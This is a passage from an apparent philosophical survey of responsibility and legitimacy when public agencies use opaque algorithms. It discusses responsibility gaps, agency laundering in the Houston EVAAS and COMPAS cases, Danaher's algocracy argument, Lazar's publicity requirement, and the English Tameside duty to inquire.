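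The argument does succeed for some people and some harms. A caseworker who receives a file without a score and without any sign that something is wrong has an excuse. So does a manager who tested the model carefully and later meets a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. A minister who inherits the system has an excuse until someone gives a warning or enough time has passed to ask about it. A responsibility gap is therefore possible for rare and surprising failures, but much harder to claim for errors that occur at a known rate.

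### Blame is only one kind of responsibility

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people who speak of "the" responsibility gap often mean different things. They distinguish four gaps, which the case of the woman with the rent arrears can illustrate.

| Form of responsibility | Question in the benefits office | When it arises |
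|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Does anyone deserve blame for her arrears? | After the harm |
| Moral accountability | Can the reviewer explain her own conduct to the woman? | When someone asks |
| Public accountability | Can the agency explain its conduct to a public forum? | When the forum asks |
| Active responsibility | Do the people who design, buy and use the model recognise their duty to prevent harm, and can they act on it? | Before the harm |

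Matthias's argument is only about blame after the fact, as are most of the direct replies to it. Even if the argument is sound, the manager is still responsible for explaining the purchase and preventing the next case.

### Four replies and what they cost

#### Somebody chose to use the system

The simplest reply is that there is no responsibility gap, because someone chose to deploy the system. A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but we can trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) also deny that such gaps exist. They argue that the harm is either blameless or the fault of someone further back, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. For them, the real problem is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

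This works well for the careless manager, but tracing leads to blame only if the earlier choice was wrong. Drinking before driving is wrong, but buying a well-tested opaque model may not be. If the purchase was not wrong, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp have to call the harm blameless, and the woman is no better off than under Matthias's theory. To this extent, the dispute is about words. In a related complaint, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

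Tracing also changes what the manager is responsible for. The manager exposed 10,000 claimants to a known risk, which is a different act from wrongly suspending one woman's payments. The woman may reasonably want someone to answer for both.

#### Many people contributed

Another answer is that everyone involved shares responsibility. Staff labelled the old claims, the vendor fitted the model, a manager set the threshold and a minister demanded savings. Each can truthfully say that their contribution would have been harmless without the others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that large bureaucracies produced this "problem of many hands" long before machine learning, and that machine learning adds new participants and makes their interaction harder to predict.

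The reply is accurate about public administration, but it can leave each person with very little responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can regularly avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm, that victims are less likely to receive compensation, and that the public may look for a scapegoat.

Some recent authors nevertheless see shared responsibility as a solution. *Introduction* (Buddeberg and Molnár-Gábor, 2026) presents four articles from a German research network on AI and responsibility. In one of them, Buddeberg argues that people share a responsibility to examine through discussion whether AI is developed and used justly. In another, Cordula Kropp and Tobias Renner use a therapeutic case to argue that responsibility arises within networks of people and machines and does not belong to individual members. These ideas are useful for deciding who should watch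 for problems, but less useful to the woman with the rent arrears, because she can question an official but not a network.

#### Officials can take responsibility through their office

A person can also become responsible by accepting a role. In *The Responsibilities of Agents*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a ship's captain, who is responsible for the ship's safety because that is what being captain means. The captain has to anticipate bad weather and obstacles. The head of a benefits agency likewise has to anticipate what the agency's tools may do to people, including tools that nobody fully understands. Ministers in parliamentary systems commonly answer for departmental mistakes they knew nothing about, and the Albanian decree similarly made the prime minister responsible for the "minister" Diella.

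Kiener (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems create responsibility gaps, and asks whether people could close them at will by taking responsibility. The answer depends on what they take on. A minister can close gaps in accountability by committing herself to explain what happened, compensate the victims or resign. But accepting responsibility cannot make it true that she knew about a fault or could have prevented it, so it cannot make her guilty if she was not already.

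This reply has two problems. "I take full responsibility" can be an empty phrase if no consequences follow. Agencies can also assign responsibility to the wrong person. Rubel and colleagues discuss Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs an impact. They also cite Ben Wagner, who describes people placed in automated processes with too little time or training to change the result. A junior caseworker who signs 60 recommendations a day and is not allowed to reject them is in this position. Holding officials responsible because of their office is fair only if they have the time, information and authority to refuse.

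#### A gap might have some value

In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue that it can be an advantage of AI systems that no one is responsible for their mistakes, because being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person. They imagine a government that must choose between human officials and an AI system to process applications for financial aid. Both are equally accurate and make the same kinds of mistakes. Most people would prefer the officials, so that someone is responsible when an applicant wrongly gets nothing, but using the AI system would spare the officials that responsibility.

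Being the one who did wrong is bad partly because of the consequences, such as punishment and guilt. Some argue that it is also bad in itself. Suppose two girls, Anna and Dora, have been in a fight in which one attacked and the other defended herself. Both have the same injuries, and nobody will ever find out who attacked. Anna's parents still have reason to hope that it was not Anna. Using a machine to make decisions can spare officials this kind of wrongdoing, because if the machine makes the mistake, no official has to be the one who did wrong.

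The paper claims only that this is one consideration in favour of a gap, and that others may outweigh it. In public administration it is probably a weak one. It benefits officials, who chose their work and are paid for it, while leaving applicants with nobody to hold responsible. A government that chose the machine to spare its staff from blame would also have to answer for that choice. The argument is more persuasive for decisions that burden officials badly even when they do everything right, although it is not meant to apply only to those.

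Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, also questions whether responsibility gaps are a problem. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne may be right that a gap has to trouble someone, but this does not refute Mainz and colleagues, because something can be bad overall and still have a good side.

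### Hiding behind the machine

Agency laundering is the opposite worry, that someone is responsible but uses the system to avoid answering for the decision. The dispute is therefore more about that person's duty to explain themselves than about how much they are to blame.

Rubel and colleagues explain the idea with a university department. Its head wants to abolish a subject but fears angering its teachers. He appoints a committee whose members he knows oppose the subject, and when the teachers complain, he says that the committee decided. He has mixed his own decision with a respectable procedure, as a money launderer mixes illegal cash with the takings of an honest business. Another head, who leaves the matter to a committee because she believes the department should be run democratically, is not laundering anything, even if she can guess the result. She only has to explain her decision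 to delegate, which everybody can see.

From this example the paper derives five conditions, all of which must hold, and applies them to two American public bodies. Houston's school district dismissed teachers partly because of their scores from EVAAS, a statistical system that rates teachers by their pupils' test results. In Wisconsin, a judge sentencing a man named Loomis referred to a score from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending.

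| Condition | Houston school district | Wisconsin trial court |
|---|---|---|
| It is responsible for some area | It hires, promotes and dismisses teachers | It sentences offenders |
| It gives something else a part in causing the outcome | EVAAS scores influence dismissals | The COMPAS score plausibly influenced the sentence |
| It credits that thing with morally relevant qualities | It says that EVAAS reliably measures pupils' progress | Its use of the score implies that the score is reliable and fair |
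| This obscures its own part in the outcome | Talk of progress obscures its choice to dismiss teachers over results they may not control | The judge also gave his own reasons, based on Loomis's conduct and record |
| It therefore fails to account for the outcome | It tells teachers that they are ineffective, which the scores do not establish | It has to justify the sentence on grounds independent of the score |

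In the Houston case, the district defended the system by referring to pupils' progress but used it to judge teachers. Pupils' progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it. Rubel and colleagues cite a 2014 statement by the American Statistical Association that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on pupils' test scores. Teachers also could not easily check their own scores, because recalculating one teacher's score meant recalculating all of them.

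The paper clears the Wisconsin court of blame because the state's supreme court, when it reviewed the case, barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to support any use of it with independent factors. This is a good rule, but it guarantees only that a judge states other reasons. As the paper acknowledges, a judge might reach a conclusion because of the score and find the other reasons afterwards. Someone reading the judgment could not tell whether this had happened.

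Organizations can appeal to a responsibility gap to avoid blame for their own choices. If a toy company sells a learning robot without testing whether it can knock over a toddler, and then says that nobody could have predicted the accident, it uses the robot's opacity to draw attention away from the missing tests. An agency can also use its staff to deflect blame, by saying that they make every decision when it has designed their work so that they can hardly ever disagree with the model.

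Rubel and colleagues leave open whether someone can launder their agency without meaning to. Intention matters for blame, but a teacher who has lost her job still cannot get a proper answer, whether the district set out to mislead her or believed its own account of the scores.

### Reliability in place of reasons

Even an official who hides nothing may have trouble answering for a decision made with an opaque system. In *Gründe geben* ("Giving reasons"), Andreas Kaminski (2019) argues that machine learning changes what people can offer as the reason for a decision. Calling something a decision implies that we can ask what the reasons for it were. Unlike causes, reasons can be good or bad, so other people can criticise them.

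Kaminski's example of an opaque system is a small neural network that reads handwritten digits and has 13,002 adjustable numbers. Someone who cannot follow its calculations can still say that it is usually right. Kaminski accepts this as a reason, but asks whether it is good enough and of the right kind. Critics of algorithms usually discuss how reliable a system is, but he thinks the kind of reason deserves as much attention.

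He imagines a judge who has no conclusive evidence against a defendant, only correct statistics showing that 95% of defendants are guilty. A conviction on this basis would be wrong, even if the figure were 98%, because the court has to decide about this one person and the figure describes a group. Next he imagines a police method that is right in 99.5% of cases and absurdly wrong in the rest, and nobody can find out which cases those are. Even if the method never failed, he believes, something would be missing, because nobody could see what connects the person with the deed. A fingerprint, by contrast, shows that the suspect touched the object.

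The case of the judge is convincing, but the case of the perfect method relies mostly on intuition. If a method never failed, many people would accept its results and only wish they understood them. Kaminski also limits his claim. He does not object to trusting a thermometer without knowing how it works, and he does not call for an end to learning systems.

In the benefits office, this suggests a distinction between choosing whom to check and deciding what to do to them. An office that cannot check every claim may look at a file because similar claims are wrong more often than most, provided that the selection is fair. But stopping a payment requires a finding about that particular claim, so the error rate among similar claims is not enough to justify it.

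Kaminski anticipates the objection that people are opaque too. Officials may lie about their reasons or not know them, but we can question them, notice vague answers and criticise what they say. He also doubts the assurance that a system only supports human decisions, because medical staff who depart from a system's recommendation can come under pressure to justify themselves. Whether public power always requires reasons that citizens can follow is a separate dispute about legitimacy.

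### The output as a step in one's own thinking

Most of this debate starts after something has gone wrong, but Dina Babushkina's *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* starts with a person who has not yet decided. She describes an AI system as a kind of plug that people insert into their own deliberation, where it supplies a belief they would otherwise have to form themselves.

Her example is a family that wants to adopt an animal it cannot see. A program with an impressive success rate analyzes a photograph and gives a high probability that the animal is a dog. The family does not know that all the wolf pictures used to train the program had snow in the background. The program might therefore mistake a wolf photographed on grass for a dog.

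Babushkina argues that a responsible person asks how to make sure that the animal is a dog, not who will be at fault if it turns out to be a wolf, because someone can be entirely willing to accept blame and still do nothing to keep the wolf out of the house. In her view, the family should adopt the animal only if it is a dog. But the family can act only on its belief that the animal is a dog, so it needs a good reason for that belief. Its only evidence is the program's output, so it has to find out whether that output is a good reason to believe anything about this animal. If it is not, the family does not yet know enough to decide.

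The duty to check applies before the decision, whatever the outcome. A family that adopts the animal without checking has acted irresponsibly even if it turns out to be a friendly dog. Opacity is not a general excuse either. Babushkina points out that a person using AI, unlike someone with a gun to their head, remains free and can look for more information.

She goes too far when she compares relying on such a system with asking a random passer-by or tossing a coin. The benefits office's model picks out wrong claims far more often than chance would, so its flags are evidence. But her main demand, that people never act on such an output without some other way of establishing the truth, still holds because most flagged claims are legitimate. The model may also do worse when the claims change, just as the dog program fails when there is no snow.

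### Does responsibility arise at all?

Elden argued in 2026, more radically than Matthias, that responsibility does not arise at all under optimisation. If this is right, even the word "gap" is misleading, because it suggests that there ought to have been responsibility.

This is partly true of routine work. When staff work down a ranked list, nobody considers whether a particular woman on it should be investigated, so a search for the person who wrongly selected her may find nobody.

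But an office cannot optimise until someone has chosen what to optimise. People chose the benefits model's target, labels and threshold, and others can ask them why they did not choose differently. Elden's thesis describes what happens when an institution stops asking such questions, but it does not show that the institution has to stop. *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* (Heilbrunn, 2026) takes the more moderate view that algorithmic government rearranges responsibility without eliminating it.

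The thesis is most plausible for large language models, which a benefits office usually buys ready-made. Even then, an official decides which files the model may read and whether its answer can affect a payment. The official can give reasons for these decisions without knowing how the model works inside.

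## Must political decisions rest on reasons that citizens can follow?

An agency can name the person who chose a system and give that person's reasons, but still leave everyone else unable to follow how the system reached a result. Some philosophers think this makes the agency's power objectionable even when the result is correct. They are concerned about legitimacy, a public body's right to impose decisions on people, including those who disagree with the decisions.

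Philosophers also disagree about what makes political decisions legitimate. Instrumentalists judge a decision by its results, such as less crime or fewer wrong payments, while proceduralists judge it by how it was made, for instance whether the people affected could understand the process and take part. Many combine the two standards. These can conflict when a system is opaque, because a benefits office may get better results from a procedure that fewer people can follow.

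### Danaher's argument from opacity

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* gives the best-known argument that opacity undermines legitimacy. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. He means the term neutrally and does not use it to describe machines seizing power. He also distinguishes opacity from the secret collection of personal data, which is a matter of privacy. An agency could obtain all its data openly and lawfully and still make decisions that nobody can follow.

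The argument builds on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people know better than others how to achieve them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund rejects this conclusion because a procedure must be justifiable to people through reasons that they can understand. Danaher makes the same point about algorithms that perform better than people:

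1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore, reliance on such systems threatens legitimacy.

The strength of the first premise depends on how much citizens must understand. Danaher thinks a tax authority must tell citizens more than that its system finds those most likely to evade tax, because respect for them as equals requires that they can examine and criticise the factors the system relies on. He does not ask for an extremely detailed understanding either, which leaves a wide range in between. If Rotterdam had published the list of 315 facts that its welfare model used, residents could have objected to the use of gender without understanding the model's decision trees, but they would not have known how much gender mattered.

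The second premise is a claim about how government is developing. Danaher supports it by pointing to secrecy laws, the difficulty of interpreting machine learning, and the habit of building new systems on top of old ones. He compares the result to an Amazon warehouse where a computer puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers understand why items are stored this way but cannot find anything without the computer. A government could reach the same position gradually, starting with systems that are easy to follow.

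This does not always happen when an office adopts an algorithm. If caseworkers have been selecting files by habit or hunch, the public may understand the selection better once it is done by a simple model with published weights. The premise is more convincing for language models and large collections of connected systems.

Danaher argues that even the people who design the systems may not understand them, in response to the possible objection that the designers are the real threat. If the designers do understand them, citizens are living under the rule of experts, which is the problem Estlund started with.

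Danaher concludes only that there is a threat to legitimacy, which a government has to weigh against the benefits of such systems. He thinks the benefits can be large, for example when an understaffed tax authority uses algorithms to find evasion, so he doubts that resisting these systems across the board would be right. *Legitimacy and automated decisions* proposes to weaken the first premise as well, so that a lack of comprehension is a reason to think a decision less legitimate but does not prove it illegitimate. This is more plausible, since few people understand how a central bank sets interest rates, and hardly anyone concludes that it has no right to set them. Under the weaker premise, a government must still justify the opacity it introduces.

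*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) goes further and argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. For example, if nobody can tell a mother why the office stopped her benefit, she loses her chance to appeal. An equally opaque model that predicts how many claims will arrive next month may violate nobody's rights. The paper adds that algorithms do not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant way, so critics of pure rule by algorithm need another argument. This problem matters less for today's governments, because officials sign the decisions and do have these duties.

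### What has to be intelligible

#### The system as a whole

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. He argues that good aims are not enough to justify power. The right people must also hold it, and they must use it within limits, under known rules that they apply consistently, and subject to challenge. From this he derives a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine that power is being used legitimately and with proper authority.

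Lazar regards this as part of legitimacy for two reasons, one of which concerns equality. Officials have power over citizens, and citizens restore the balance by setting limits on officials. If citizens cannot tell whether officials respect those limits, they do not relate to them as equals, even if the officials happen to behave perfectly.

The other reason concerns authority. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables through a secret random draw and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. Since the constable cannot prove the appointment and you cannot check it, Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority. The example is persuasive about who may give orders, but it does not show that citizens must know the reasons behind each order. A constable who can prove the appointment can still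 give an order for a bad reason. To show that citizens need access to reasons, Lazar has to rely on his argument about equality and a further one about self-determination.

In that further argument, Lazar compares a community that relies on models even scientists cannot understand with a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. This person seems less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right, and Lazar thinks the community is in a similar position. But astrology has no record of success that would justify following it, while an office can test a model on thousands of past claims. A closer comparison is a patient who takes a well-tested medicine although nobody knows how it works. She can say why she trusts it, and she seems to have given up much less control over her life.

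The publicity requirement usually obliges an agency to explain its system as a whole rather than each output, because the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community. The agency would have to show which rules the system applies, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, whether small changes in the data would overturn its results, and who authorised what. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent people debt notices after averaging their income over time, and people could see that this rule was wrong once they knew about it.

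Lazar also says that agencies can explain a system in confidence to the public's representatives if they fear that people would exploit it once it was published. An army, for example, might explain its use of AI to a parliamentary committee without revealing it to the enemy.

#### The reasons for a decision about one person

An explanation of the whole system may satisfy the public without explaining the decision in a claimant's own case. A stricter requirement draws on the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, who argues that people must be treated as equals and be able to see that they are. Christiano was writing mainly about lawmaking. If we extend his idea to courts and agencies, a decision needs reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case and are accessible to the person affected and to others with a stake in it.

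Publishing the model would not be enough to meet this requirement. Kaminski's objection to convicting a defendant on statistics applies even when everyone can read the statistics. The police may not fine a woman for speeding just because drivers of her kind of sports car often speed.

The requirement still leaves room for opaque tools. Nobody asks a police officer to explain how she recognised a driver from his licence photograph, so a camera doing the same job needs no explanation either. For tasks that used to require reasons, an authority could use an opaque system if it gives public reasons for introducing it and if any appeal goes to people who decide by reasons the claimant can follow. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes a similar position. It calls opacity a "legitimacy defect" but accepts that nobody has to be able to analyse every output, as long as the framework governing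 the system gives reasons ordinary people can understand.

The benefits office could therefore still use an unexplained score to select claims for review, but a letter that stops a payment would have to cite a finding, such as undeclared income, and the rule that makes it relevant. Such a letter can be correct even if the claim was selected unfairly. The Dutch authorities could have written a proper letter to every parent and still have chosen many of them partly because of their nationality. Only an examination of the whole system would have revealed this, so the office needs to explain both its individual decisions and the system as a whole.

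#### The standards behind the system

Even a complete explanation may fail to persuade. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) imagines a bank that refuses someone a loan and explains exactly how its scoring system works. The applicant replies that it is wrong to judge her by what other people did. Explaining the bank's standards is only a formality if they always prevail, but if the applicant's always do, anyone can veto even the most careful system.

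Binns looks for a solution in public reason, which requires those who exercise power to justify it by principles that all reasonable people could accept despite their disagreements. Estlund's example is that even if the Pope had a direct line to God, a state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. In the same way, an agency should be able to defend its system's assumptions about the world and about fairness. For instance, being a woman may correlate with careful driving without causing it, and people can ask whether a correlation alone justifies treating someone differently. Public reason also rules out some complaints. A tenant whom landlords used to favour because of his religion has no valid objection when a new system ends the favouritism.

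According to Binns, citizens may need to understand a system's goals more than its workings. For example, whether a search engine favours popular or original pages may matter more than exactly how it ranks them. He also suggests that if an agency can justify an answer only by saying that a neural network produced it, the justification may fail.

People who agree on general principles can still disagree about a threshold. Two citizens may both believe in equality and honest use of public money, yet one would accept 700 needless reviews to find 300 wrong claims and the other would not. Public reason rules out some answers, such as checking foreigners because officials dislike them, but somebody still has to choose among the rest.

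An agency might also announce one goal and pursue another. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* describes officials as agents of the public who control how a system handles errors and trade-offs, while the public usually sees only the outputs. A statement of goals is therefore of little use unless outsiders can check it against what the system does. In most countries, they would have trouble even learning that a system exists. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require governments to disclose their algorithmic systems, the lowest result on any of its indicators. Canada, one of the exceptions, requires federal departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish information about them.

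### Are human decisions any easier to follow?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard. A loan officer may be influenced by an applicant's clothes without noticing it and later give a respectable reason for refusing the loan. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, summarises their argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent.

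There is good evidence that people often misdescribe their own decisions. *Legitimacy and automated decisions* cites research on judges deciding on bail. The judges named a complex set of considerations, including the defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanations, but they object to demanding that an AI system reveal its inner workings when nobody asks this of a person. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between describing behaviour in terms of physics, design, or beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, we want to hear that she is saving for a house, and a record of her brain activity would be useless. Zerilli and colleagues criticise a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which found it unacceptable to use AI that substantially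 affects someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. They fear that such rules would keep useful systems out of the areas that could gain most from them.

They are right about the amount of detail, since a claimant would gain nothing from the answers to 4,500 questions in 500 decision trees. But citizens may still have reason to demand more from agencies that use opaque systems. Lazar replies that an institution can explain which procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had the authority to decide, without looking into anybody's mind. The bail research supports him, because researchers could discover what influenced the judges by comparing their decisions with the prosecutors' recommendations.

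Stated reasons are useful even when they are not entirely sincere. If a judge cites a defendant's ties to the community as the reason for releasing him, the next defendant with similar ties can ask for the same treatment. A risk score gives the next defendant no comparable reason to cite unless an official turns it into a stated rule.

Scale is another reason to hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. A fault in a model can affect every claimant in the country, far more people than one prejudiced caseworker could. Lazar notes that the chief executive of the company behind COMPAS, the American risk tool, could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than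 people in two kinds of situations.

Still, the objection should worry agencies that plan to solve the problem by handing decisions back to staff. If nobody records caseworkers' reasons or compares their decisions, citizens may find those decisions as hard to check as the model's.

### Can better decisions make up for opacity?

*Legitimacy and automated decisions* tells a series of stories about Queen Oona, who judges criminal cases. Like real judges, she is sometimes hungry, biased or keen to please important people. She appoints a sage who looks at the same evidence and says whether the defendant is guilty, but never explains why. Trustworthy auditors find that the queen makes fewer mistakes with the sage's advice than without it, so the appointment looks like an improvement.

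In another story, the queen becomes more accurate through experience but can no longer put all her reasons into words. Most people would probably welcome this too. In a third, she reaches the same accuracy by deferring to the sage whenever they disagree. The paper argues that if we accept the experienced queen, we should also accept the one who defers, since neither can fully explain her decisions and both are right equally often.

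These stories depend heavily on auditors who know who is guilty, without explaining how they know. A benefits office often has no such auditors. In the Dutch affair, staff themselves decided which applications counted as incorrect, and they included those with trivial omissions. A government that wants citizens to accept opacity for the sake of accuracy must therefore let them examine how it measured accuracy.

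The same paper also argues that citizens would probably not use better explanations. Learning how an algorithm works takes time, and a single vote rarely changes anything, so most people have good reason not to bother. But the paper also says that a chance to understand can be unfair if some people cannot use it in practice. It gives the example of a city that holds a public consultation in a place people can reach only by helicopter. Anyone may attend, but the poor cannot afford to. An algorithm that people can understand only after expensive training excludes the poor in a similar way, and they are often the people whose lives it affects most. In the end, the paper leans towards judging systems by their results, since voters already know little about how governments make decisions.

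A few informed people can do more for the rest than that suggests. Most residents of Rotterdam never studied the welfare model, but they benefited from the journalists who did. Lazar's requirement can also be met without every voter reading the documentation, but somebody outside the agency must have access, and other citizens must have some reason to trust what that person reports.

Lazar discusses a harder case, in which a patient must choose between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that works better for unknown reasons. Most people would choose the second. He replies that medical trials can measure whether a treatment works, that patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and that doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. Governments often lack all three advantages. Opacity is easier to accept when they have them. For instance, if a model forecasts next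 month's claims, the office can compare the forecast with the actual number and has no obvious motive to distort it.

One can go further than permitting such systems and argue that governments will have a moral duty to consult one if engineers ever build an ethically robust system that demonstrably decides better than politicians. This argument rests on the philosopher Jason Brennan's competence principle, under which depriving people of liberty or property through incompetent decisions is presumed to be unjust. Politicians could still reject the system's advice.

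Supporters of this view point to a review of 136 studies that compared human experts with statistical methods. The statistical methods did better in about half of the studies and roughly as well as the experts in the rest. But the studies mostly tested predictions that researchers could later check, such as whether a patient would recover. They do not show whether a system would choose well between lower taxes and more hospitals, because people disagree about what choosing well would mean. Supporters respond that if nobody can tell which policy was better, nobody can show that the machine did harm. That may be true, but then nobody can show that the machine decided better either, and the duty to consult it arises only if that can be shown.

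### Setting goals and choosing means

A common compromise allows algorithms to help find the means to a goal but not to set the goal. In a democracy, people argue about what a system should optimise, and the answer may change after the next election. A model has no set of correct answers about abortion or same-sex marriage to learn from. Even when nearly everyone shares a goal, such as less crime, they may disagree about how much freedom to give up for it.

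The compromise becomes less clear when someone has to build the system. Suppose parliament instructs the benefits office to reduce payment errors, whether they harm the state or the claimant. The office can review 1,000 more claims and has to choose between two groups.

| Group | Claims | Wrong claims | Average error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed people | 1,000 | 100, all overpaid | €3,000 | €300,000 |
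| People with changing working hours | 1,000 | 300, all underpaid | €500 | €150,000 |

If the model's target is the number of wrong claims, the office will review the people with changing hours, and 300 of them will receive money they were owed. If the target is the total amount in euros, the office will review the self-employed and try to recover €300,000. Both targets follow parliament's instruction and treat overpayments and underpayments alike, but the choice between them determines whether the state mainly helps underpaid workers or recovers money from the self-employed. An engineer who chooses euros because the data are easier to handle has set a political goal, perhaps without noticing.

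The division between goals and means therefore does not match the division between politicians and technicians. This has little to do with opacity, because a perfectly readable model would involve the same choice. So the most political part of a system may be one of the easiest to publish. The office can tell parliament that it has to choose between counting people and counting euros, even if nobody can explain the resulting scores.

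Lazar's account of authority explains why parliament, or someone answerable to it, should make that choice. Public bodies act in citizens' name, so citizens have to authorise them. When a government leaves the target to a vendor, the vendor can change the effect of a law without authority to do so. Lazar sees something similar online, where governments have left copyright enforcement largely to platforms. Because platforms risk liability if they leave illegal copies up, they tend to remove too much, which in effect rewrites the law.

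### Arendt and the beginning of something new

The political theorist Hannah Arendt offers a different reason for keeping political goals under human control, based on her ideas of plurality, natality and judgment. Plurality means that politics takes place among equals who see the world differently. Natality means that everyone who is born can begin something nobody could have predicted. Judgment, as she understood it, is the ability to assess a particular situation without a ready-made rule, partly by imagining how it looks from other people's positions.

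Each of these ideas can support an objection to leaving political goals to a learning system. Training combines many views into one measure of success, which removes the disagreement that politics exists to deal with. The system learns from past cases, while political action sometimes breaks with the past. A model trained on the marriages and careers of 1900 would have predicted the future of women badly, because women and men changed what they were willing to accept. And a system can apply a learned rule without having to defend it to people who disagree.

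The argument is strong against a government that predicts what people want instead of asking them, but weaker against one that only uses a language model for advice. A model can propose options that no politician had considered, and it can describe how a policy might look to farmers, tenants or people abroad. Officials who follow precedent can also be stuck in the past. But a model cannot replace citizens persuading one another and then living with what they have started together.

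Transparency would not answer this objection. Even if every citizen understood exactly how a system had calculated the ideal budget, they would have missed the chance to decide on it together. Arendt's ideas explain a discomfort that remains even after citizens have received every explanation they demanded.

### What people accept in experiments

An online experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, published in 2020, examined whether people regard such decisions as legitimate. Its 572 participants each assessed one of three arrangements for decision-making in the European Union, in which politicians decided alone, an AI system decided alone, or the two decided together. Participants thought that politicians deciding alone gave citizens the most opportunity to take part. They saw no difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI in the quality of the process or its results.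 They tended to regard the AI deciding alone as illegitimate.

The result fits the view that people accept machines more readily as advisers than as rulers. But the participants were judging a description and had not lost a benefit or tried to appeal. Most people also find it easier to accept an AI adviser before they know its advice.

Other findings vary with the task and the question asked. Some studies found that people accept AI for simple administrative work. In a 2019 survey by IE University in Spain, about three in ten respondents in Germany could imagine machines taking over from politicians. It is unclear whether they trusted machines or were just dissatisfied with politicians.

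The psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think that people demand more explanation from algorithms than from humans because they wrongly believe that they already understand how humans decide (reported in Young 2022). Three of their experiments suggest that people do ask for less transparency from human decision-makers. This helps explain the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues complain about, but it does not show whether the standard for algorithms is too high or the one for people is too low.

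*Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* warns that researchers often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. Citizens may accept a system because they do not know about its errors, or reject a fair one because they dislike computers. Surveys can measure whether people will tolerate a system, but the public did not know enough to object to the Dutch childcare model until it had been running for more than six years.

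## What must an official do before acting on an unexplained recommendation?

Under English public law, an authority must take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs before it makes a decision. This is called the Tameside duty, after a 1976 dispute about grammar schools. It now matters for AI because Britain's newest safeguards on automated decisions do not apply when an official plays a real part in the decision. What that official must know before signing therefore depends on the older law.

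### The duty to inquire

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) recounts the dispute. Tameside's council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. After a local election, a new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary doubted that the council could finish in time, called its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

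The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq argues that the duty also covers officials who rely on AI. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the official should investigate both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How far this inquiry goes depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output. Much like the education secretary, a caseworker who suspends a woman's benefit because of a high score has a warning sign but has not found out how much it means.

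The courts require little inquiry before an official acts. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court explained that it is mainly up to the authority what to investigate and how thoroughly. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. In *Balajigari*, a 2019 immigration case, the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that it has the relevant information.

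Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where a system puts fundamental rights at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, the system's reliability becomes central to the decision.

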